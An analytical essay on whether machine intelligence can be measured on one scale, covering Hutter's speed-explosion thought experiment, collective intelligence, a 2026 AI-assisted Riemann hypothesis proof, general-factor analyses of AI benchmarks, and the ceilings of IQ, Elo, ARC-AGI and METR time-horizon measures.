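If Deutsch is right, speed is most of what there is to gain. Hutter asked in 2012 whether intelligence has a ceiling. He also asked who would notice if computers became enormously faster. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants, whom he calls "insiders", start out as software copies of human minds. He calls the ordinary people who watch from the real world "outsiders".

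If faster computers speed up the whole virtual world evenly, the people inside notice no change, because their clocks and everything around them speed up as much as their thoughts. Those who could observe the real world would see it slow down, and the people in it would seem slower but not less intelligent. If the speed rose steeply enough, the people inside could live through an endless future in a finite amount of real time, and the outside world would appear to them to slow to a stop.

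The outsiders could keep up for a while by recording events and replaying them slowly. But when the virtual world runs a thousand times faster than the real one, a day's recording takes almost three years to watch. Eventually their equipment would fail to capture the details, and they would be left with rough statistics, like someone who knows the temperature of a gas but not where its molecules are. Hutter thinks what they saw might become indistinguishable from noise. The insiders have good reason to compress their data to save memory, and fully compressed data looks random, because any pattern left in it could be used to compress it further.

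Hutter wonders in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened when the insiders notice nothing and the outsiders see noise. He compares it to a tree that falls in a forest with nobody around to hear it.

If extra computing power speeds up minds and their surroundings equally, there is a speed explosion, but intelligence doesn't seem to have increased, because none of the minds has become any better at thinking. The result is less clear if the extra power is used in other ways. If it adds more inhabitants, each is as bright as before, though the bigger society may invent more. If it speeds up only the minds, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, and Hutter expects them to make better decisions until they run short of information. A chess player with an hour for each move plays better than the same player with ten seconds. Anyone who judges minds by what they do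 in a given amount of real time will therefore see a faster mind as more intelligent, and Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

A real increase in intelligence would also be easier to detect than the analogy of the tree in the forest suggests. Hutter supposes that insiders can keep backups of themselves, so an insider could test last year's copy on this year's problems. Outsiders can often check answers that they could never have found. If the insiders sent out the factors of a huge encryption key, outsiders could see that they had done something difficult without following their conversations. Outsiders would see only noise if the insiders stopped sending them anything they could check.

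### Intelligence as a property of groups

Hutter is unsure whether adding minds to a group makes it more intelligent. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear connection between how many people make a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Others think intelligence has always belonged to groups. In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence would emerge from a network of people, computers and other technology rather than from an isolated machine.

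Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and say it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new kinds of social unit, not better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

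Single models can also produce something like a debate. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer, generate different points of view that question and correct one another. When researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, and the habit grows when developers reward a model only for getting the right answer. This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that intelligence belongs to groups, since a single model produces every side of the debate.

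The history also required individuals who were capable of it. Vinge's question about the dog applies here too, because a thousand ordinary dogs wouldn't form a bureaucracy. Larger groups can also achieve less than their size would suggest. One commenter on the guide to Bostrom's chapter used several lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total number of advances would have stayed roughly the same. He blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

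If intelligence belongs partly to groups and tools, the question "How intelligent is this machine?" is incomplete unless it specifies what tools and help the machine may use. The answer may change if the machine has a proof checker, a thousand copies of itself or a team of people to consult. Copying makes it particularly hard to decide what counts as one machine. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can copy their memories as well as their code, and that identical copies can keep sharing what they learn.

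The comparison also depends on which tools the humans have. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The date matters because without it, people could match any machine by building it and then using it. Deutsch's second premise allows this. The premise is reasonable as a claim about what people can eventually achieve, but it means that nothing could count as superhuman for long.

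### Understanding a proof of 17 million lines

Deutsch says that people could follow any explanation in principle, but that ability would be of little use for an explanation that took longer than a lifetime to follow. A recent proof gives some idea of how large the gap between principle and practice can be.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof took them about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). They wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day. Alpöge chose the approach, but he said Claude then "far outpaced me". He warned that his own summary of Claude's parts of the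 proof "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours every day would need 97 years to finish the proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. At the same pace, these would take about 20 months and five months to read. Most of the original text was unnecessary, and its length alone had made the proof look further beyond human reach than it was.

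A person can read it without understanding it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, tried to explain the ideas with the help of three AI systems. His draft of November 22 was 265 pages long and still had gaps. Two weeks after the announcement, it is too early to say how long a full explanation will take.

An earlier proof fits Deutsch's view fairly well. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full one, and mathematicians who analyzed the proof found many familiar ideas in it. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), said people may not have had "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. A mind with more memory and more time would have an obvious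 advantage at that. At first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to Keating. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) says the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. The same article mentions a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI.

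Extra time might still not help with some proofs. Suppose a reader takes in 480 lines a day and forgets 1 percent of what she knows each day. Her knowledge levels off at 48,000 lines, because at that point she forgets as much each day as she reads. However long she lived, she would never hold even the compact proof in her head at once. Mathematicians deal with this limit by finding an idea that replaces thousands of lines, but some truths may have no such shortcut. Logicians have proved that in any standard system of mathematics, some short theorems have no short proofs, and that no computable formula can set an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof.

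Deutsch would tell the reader to extend her memory. She might then understand the proof, but that wouldn't help anyone who hadn't done the same. A commenter in the thread on Deutsch gives his own childhood as an example. In kindergarten he could have learned every symbol manipulation he needed for Boolean logic, but nobody could have explained to him what group theory implies for semiconductors, even though he had the same kind of mind then as he does now.

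## Whether abilities rise together in machines

People who want one scale for all minds and people who see only a loose collection of abilities disagree partly about whether machines that do better at one thing are usually better at everything else, which anyone can check. If they are, it hardly matters how one weights the abilities, and a single number loses little information.

Suppose two researchers each build an intelligence score by averaging five tests, with no test in common. If every pair of the ten tests correlates at 0.73, the two scores correlate at 0.93 and will rank machines in almost the same order. If every pair correlates at only 0.1, the two scores correlate at 0.36, and the researchers will often disagree about which of two machines is more intelligent.

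Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, typically correlated at 0.79, and benchmarks in different categories at 0.68. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

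### One index from 41 benchmarks

Few models have scores on the same benchmarks, because developers stop using a benchmark once the best models score near the maximum, and old models would score close to zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-takers' ability from the same table of results. Epoch AI applies the method to 41 benchmarks.

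The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

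The method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, a newer one scores 88 percent on that benchmark and 50 percent on a hard one, and the newest scores 88 percent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, a score of 88 percent means a model is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one, and the newest model is 40 points above the oldest. The 40-point gap is meaningful only if both benchmarks draw on the same ability, which they would not if the easy one tested spelling and the hard one tested surgery.

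Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Both numbers are arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless, as it is for IQs.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, concede that no single number really captures what a model can do. They used one to see how far it would get them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every test. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. Its misses had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. (Epoch also publishes separate indices for software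 engineering and mathematics.)

### What one factor leaves over

Another way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With five tests and many models, the first sum, called the first component, would account for little more than 20 percent of the variation if the tests were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

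Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. On those five tests, a single component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 percent that Krakauer gives as typical for people. Krakauer also cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a dominant general factor but preferred to call it general achievement because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

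Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used newer and more varied benchmarks and got a weaker result:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, allowing for release dates | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

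Even half may be too high, because Epoch filled the gaps in its table with scores from models that had done similarly on other tests. This probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

Epoch's second component was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The writer couldn't interpret it until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all made by Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all made by OpenAI.

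In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions, rather than total scores, from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, ranging from six unrelated abilities to a single ability, and preferred a structure with one general factor plus a smaller separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose consistently with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Most of the smaller factors barely changed with size, and the one for following instructions depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model.

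A common factor can be useful for ranking models in general but a poor guide to which model is best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on their general factor, about 90 percent of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from its top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent.

### How the range of models changes the answer

Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate more strongly across a wide range of models than across a narrow one. Epoch AI warns that any two benchmarks will tend to correlate if both have been used to test everything from GPT-2 to recent models. Similarly, leg length and weight correlate almost perfectly across mammals from mice to elephants, but much less among adult elephants.

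To see how large the effect can be, suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a part specific to the test, and that the general ability has nine times the variance of the specific part. Two tests then correlate at 0.9. If we keep only the best models, and their general ability is spread over a third of the original range, its variance falls to a ninth of what it was. The two parts then vary equally, so the correlation drops to 0.5 even though no model has changed.

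This is a reason to be careful with Krakauer's claim that the general factor peaked in 2023–24 and then weakened as developers began building models that reason at length before they answer. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from the earlier period, and 64 percent among four models from the later one. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm the change, and even random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component that accounts for around 60 percent of the variation.

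He also removed the first component from the five core tests and found that the remaining scores mostly correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The five tests count about equally towards the first component, so each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. This forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. It is more informative that competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated after he removed the component, as were school arithmetic and coding.

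Newer models tend to do better on every test, but this explains only part of the general factor. When Krakauer compared each model with the trend for its release date, all ten correlations between the five tests remained positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

### What the common factor could be

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities and each takes separate work, but customers want all of them and the big developers can afford to provide them. These developers also train their models on similar text and increase computing power at about the same time.

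The tests may also correlate simply because people chose similar ones. Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies are problems with a definite answer that a computer can check, so it would be unsurprising if a model good at some of them were good at the others.

Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Source of the common factor | Among models of the same size and date | Extra training in one skill | A new and unusual test |
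|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | Tests still correlate | Improves the other skills too | Ranks models as the old tests do |
| Shared data and computation | Tests correlate much less | Improves mainly that skill | Ranks them the same way only if developers trained for something like it |
| Choice of tests | The usual tests still correlate | Improves similar skills | Often ranks them differently |

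Psychologists likewise disagree about whether *g* causes people's test scores or only summarises them. According to mutualism, a theory Krakauer mentions, the scores correlate because abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more facts, and knowing more facts makes reading easier. Something similar could happen in a language model during training, and its abilities would then rise together without being a single ability.

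The evidence from machines is mixed so far. The general factor's close connection with size fits both a single ability and shared computation, because a larger model usually gets more of everything. Comparing models with the trend for their date doesn't separate the two explanations either, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. Epoch thinks Claudiness is a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and office work, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

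Hardy and colleagues found a similar sign in the effects of tuning. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor for following instructions, as expected, but worse on the factor for "soft" reasoning. Only the gain was highly consistent across the analysis. They can't rule out that other differences between the tuned models and the rest caused these results, but a single ability would not produce a trade-off.

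Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they couldn't have seen in training, but outsiders don't know what the models have seen. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) comes fairly close to such a test with newly generated puzzles that ask models to continue a sequence. For example, one sequence begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia" and continues clockwise round the Mediterranean. The scores of twelve models correlated with their places on the ECI at 0.76. That supports a common factor, though with only twelve models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to above 0.9. The puzzles were new, but continuing a sequence is one of the oldest kinds of question in intelligence testing, and developers have surely trained their models on many like it.

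### Famous theorems and freelance work

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on only 41.3 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would usually be able to complete far more of those projects, at least after some practice with the software.

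OpenAI's models are even more uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model also matched or beat people at solving the games in few moves. For the games, the model was run with OpenAI's own software around it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives a score of 62.7 percent with the standard set-up. Yet Anthropic's comparison puts GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

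Abilities can be at very different levels and still rise together, so this lopsided profile is weaker evidence against a common factor than it looks. A ten-year-old may read as well as many adults and be physically weaker than nearly all of them, but among children, reading and strength rise together because both improve with age. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, while models also became much better at mathematics. Performance on freelance work seems to have risen along with other abilities, from a much lower starting point. Because the profile is lopsided, though, one number cannot describe how a machine compares with people.

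Evidence against abilities rising together would have to be an ability that did not improve while the others did. The best candidate is judgment about research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They then asked models which proposal the researchers had preferred in each of 92 pairs where the preference was strong and confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 percent right, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at practical tasks, did about as well as guessing. In Sarah Wang's rerun in November, newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

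If a single ability determined performance on every test, the model that topped the mathematics tests should have done better than that. But with only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100, so luck could account for most of the differences between models. A test this noisy would also correlate weakly with every other test, even if they all measured the same ability. The gap between models and researchers is less likely to be due to luck. However, one commenter on *TASTE* thought that neither side had been given a fair chance, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and Fable did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

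Other studies find a similar weakness at choosing. *rTaste* (2026) had models read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments and pick the best. About three in five of the larger models' proposals met the standard, compared with one in five for two smaller models, so the ability to propose experiments seems to rise with size. But the experiment a model picked was not detectably better than the one it had written down first. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who didn't know which proposals came from models rated the models' proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chances of success. Even in drug research, where experiments eventually show whether a choice was right, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6 Astra was better at explaining evidence than at selecting compounds.

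Developers can easily train a model on problems with checkable answers, but not on judging which research will pay off. So the contingent explanation predicts roughly this pattern, while proponents of the deep explanation have to explain why so little of the improvement in mathematics has carried over. This also affects I. J. Good's argument, because a machine that designs its successor has to choose which ideas to pursue.

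The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems and then has trouble working out what the user wanted. This natural way of talking shows how a common factor can come from the choice of tests. If people use another name, such as "wisdom" or "taste", for each ability that doesn't rise with the others, the abilities they still call intelligence will correlate strongly.

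### A profile, or generality, in place of intelligence

One response is to stop combining the scores. Krakauer describes a 2025 definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human abilities, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow ones at the bottom. The definition covers ten broad abilities, so it can show where a machine is strong and where it is weak.

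Hendrycks and colleagues also add the ten abilities together with equal weights, which brings back the problem they had avoided. A machine that was perfect at nine abilities but had no lasting memory would score 90 percent, and so would one that was 90 percent proficient at all ten. The second machine could do most jobs reasonably well, while the first would have to relearn every job each day. The list also describes how abilities vary among people, and nobody has shown that they vary the same way among machines.

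In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose replacing intelligence with generality. They argue that people who test for intelligence tend to assume three things: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and that success comes from a real property inside the system. They consider only the first assumption necessary. In their example, engineers build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineers can aim for good average performance across all three sports without believing in "athletic intelligence", and if they train the robot only for handball and badminton, it will fail at polo.

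One definition of a model's generality is its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is nearly Legg and Hutter's formula without the preference for simple environments. Someone still has to choose the distribution, which amounts to choosing how much weight each task gets.

Dhar and colleagues note that an average score doesn't show which tasks a model fails, since one model may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, plot the model's success rate at each level, and measure how widely its successes are spread. They count a model with a narrower spread as more general. This separates a model that succeeds at everything up to a certain difficulty from one with scattered successes, but on its own it gives odd results. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves every task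 up to difficulty 8, the weaker model is eight times as general by their formula, although the stronger one can do everything it can do and much more. The measure makes sense only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the model can solve, so it can't replace a scale of ability.

Whether to report a profile of abilities or a single score depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. If ten abilities always rose and fell together, one score would convey as much as all ten. A single score already works well for ranking models of very different sizes and release dates. But a profile gives more information for choosing between the best models released in the same month, or for comparing any of them with people.

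### An experiment on ten copies

This evidence can't show whether models have one underlying ability or many abilities that developers improve at the same time, because it all comes from commercial models. Developers could investigate this by training copies of the same model differently, whereas psychologists can't raise the same child repeatedly with different schooling.

Researchers could take ten copies of one model and give each the same amount of extra training in a different skill, such as mathematics, coding, vision or choosing between research proposals. An eleventh copy would get the same amount of training on ordinary text, to show how much any extra training helps. They would then test every copy on all ten skills, using new questions and enough of them to avoid the noise in TASTE, and repeat the experiment with larger models.

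The results would fill a ten-by-ten table. If the skills depend on one ability, training in any of them should improve all ten by similar amounts. If they are separate, training in one should improve only that one. The truth is probably in between, and the table would show how much training in each skill improves the others. If a course in mathematics improved a model's choice of research proposals half as much as a course in choosing proposals did, it would be reasonable to say that such models have a general ability. If it helped only a twentieth as much, the common factor would mostly reflect which training developers had decided to pay for.

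## Whether tests tied to human performance can measure more than human performance

An experiment like that works only if the tests can measure performance better than the best copy's. This is a growing problem, because people write nearly all the tests and human performance is usually the standard for scoring them. A score may be the percentage correct on questions that somebody already knew how to answer, a rank among human test-takers, or the number of hours a professional would need to do the same job. Each of these measures stops working at some level above the human range, but the level and the reason differ.

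### An IQ of 6,455

An IQ score is a person's rank among other people, converted into a number, so the highest IQ a test can support depends on how many people took it. In a sample of 2,000, the best performer does better than about 99.95 percent of people, which gives an IQ of about 149. If everyone alive took the test, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195.

An IQ of 200 is 100 points above the mean, or 6.67 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that high, and the world has only a little over eight billion people. The number therefore has no population behind it. (When newspapers credit a child prodigy with an IQ of 200, it usually comes from the old mental-age formula.)

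In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do, or even whether it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions. Treating the score as a measure of rarity among humans doesn't help either. It is about 424 standard deviations above the mean, so we would expect to find one person with that score only in a population whose size has about 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

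A psychologist could instead drop the ranking, count right answers, and give the machine harder questions. The count would keep rising, but nobody would know how much ability each extra answer represented. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the same criticism of AI benchmarks. A model with a higher score is probably better, but a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability or almost none.

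### Full marks

A test is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues point out that a really good model and an extremely good one then both get 100 percent, just as a bad model and a terrible one both get zero. Under their formula for the Epoch index, a model 60 points above the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 scores 99.75 percent, and a model 80 points above it scores 99.97 percent. These two models are as far apart as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but on a 200-question test neither would be likely to get more than one question wrong.

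The usual response is to write a harder test, which costs more each time. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had cost about $100,000.

The ARC-AGI series has gone through the cycle three times. It is based on the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Fletcher and Khan explain that Chollet objects to measuring the skills themselves because developers can produce them with large amounts of data or narrow tuning, and skills produced this way reveal little about how the system would cope with something new. By this definition, a person who reaches a given standard at chess after 100 games has shown more intelligence than one who needs 10,000, even though a match between them would probably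 end level.

This definition allows for intelligence above the human level, since a machine might learn from half as much experience as any person needs. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Once that gap closes, the tests can't measure further improvement.

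In the first two versions, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of a visual puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives that model's scores in July 2026 as 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In the foundation's own contest, where entries have to run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent this December, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. It lasted about six months:

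| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Record until July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's software |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% with a special set-up |

ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula discards most of the evidence about superhuman play. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score on each level as (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. If people need 20 moves, a machine that takes 40 gets 0.25 and one that takes 20 gets 1. A machine that takes 10 also gets 1, though it would get 4 without the maximum.

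The foundation's move counts still show that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The counts do measure performance above the human level, although the median is an easier standard to beat than the second-best of ten first-time players, which The Decoder reported as the standard at the launch. There isn't much room for further improvement, because a player who starts out knowing nothing has to use some moves to find out the rules. If a game could follow any of eight equally likely rules, and each exploratory move answers one yes-or-no question, no player can be sure of identifying the rule in fewer than three moves.

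Machines also look less efficient when efficiency is measured in money instead of moves, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, or more than $170 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 a game.

Chollet's worry that training can raise scores without raising intelligence applies to his own tests. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but his test can't show whether Anthropic did that. Scores also depend on how the test is set up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores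 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, with no change to the model itself, when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

### Ratings from games between machines

Competition gets rid of the human ceiling, because a machine can always play another machine. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

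1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points predicts a score of 10/11, or about 91 percent, and a lead of 800 predicts 99 percent. Only the difference matters, so the zero is as arbitrary as it is for IQs, and a player rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as a player rated 1,500. A 400-point lead does mean odds of ten to one (when there are no draws), but those are odds of winning a game, and nobody has shown that they are proportional to anything in the players.

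Ratings can rise far above human levels because each program needs to play only programs near its own strength. In 2017 DeepMind gave its Go program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. With that gap, the older program would be expected to win about one game in 4,100. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games of their match, but it would probably have done that with a lead of only 1,000 points, so the precise gap depends on games against programs of intermediate strength.

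Draws compress the rating scale near the top. Suppose a chess engine played 100 games against a perfect opponent, drawing 98 and losing two. It would score 49 percent, so the perfect player would be rated only seven points higher. That player might understand chess far better, but if the engine rarely makes a losing mistake, the results won't show it. Luck compresses the whole scale. If a coin toss decided half of all games, even a player who beat a beginner in all the rest would score only 75 percent, a lead of about 190 points. The distance from beginner to perfection therefore depends on the game, and a 700-point lead can't mean the same thing in Go as in poker.

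Elo also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order, so anyone who beats a strong player should beat a weak one even more easily. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than the best professionals. He used a trap that researchers had found by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. That program could beat KataGo but would lose to ordinary human players, who would lose to KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can represent all three results.

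### Hours of human work

The evaluator METR uses human completion times to measure tasks rather than test-takers, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. It runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

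The original curve assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever the time a task takes humans doubles. If a model has a horizon of two hours and its odds halve with each doubling, it will succeed on half of the two-hour tasks, a third of the four-hour tasks and a fifth of the eight-hour tasks.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon doesn't measure how fast a model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people, but a model that did a week's task in one minute would get the same horizon as one that took the whole week.

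Time horizons may not be a ratio scale of ability, even though hours have equal steps and a true zero. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks get harder for models fairly steadily as the time humans need increases, except between about two and thirty minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that METR lacked valid human timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

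Time horizons saturate as well, because METR can't locate the upper end of a model's range unless the model fails some tasks. In April 2026 Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With fewer failures, the estimates depended more on the statistical analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed the earlier ones less. In November METR added much longer tasks, but it had to estimate how long people would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues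 (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

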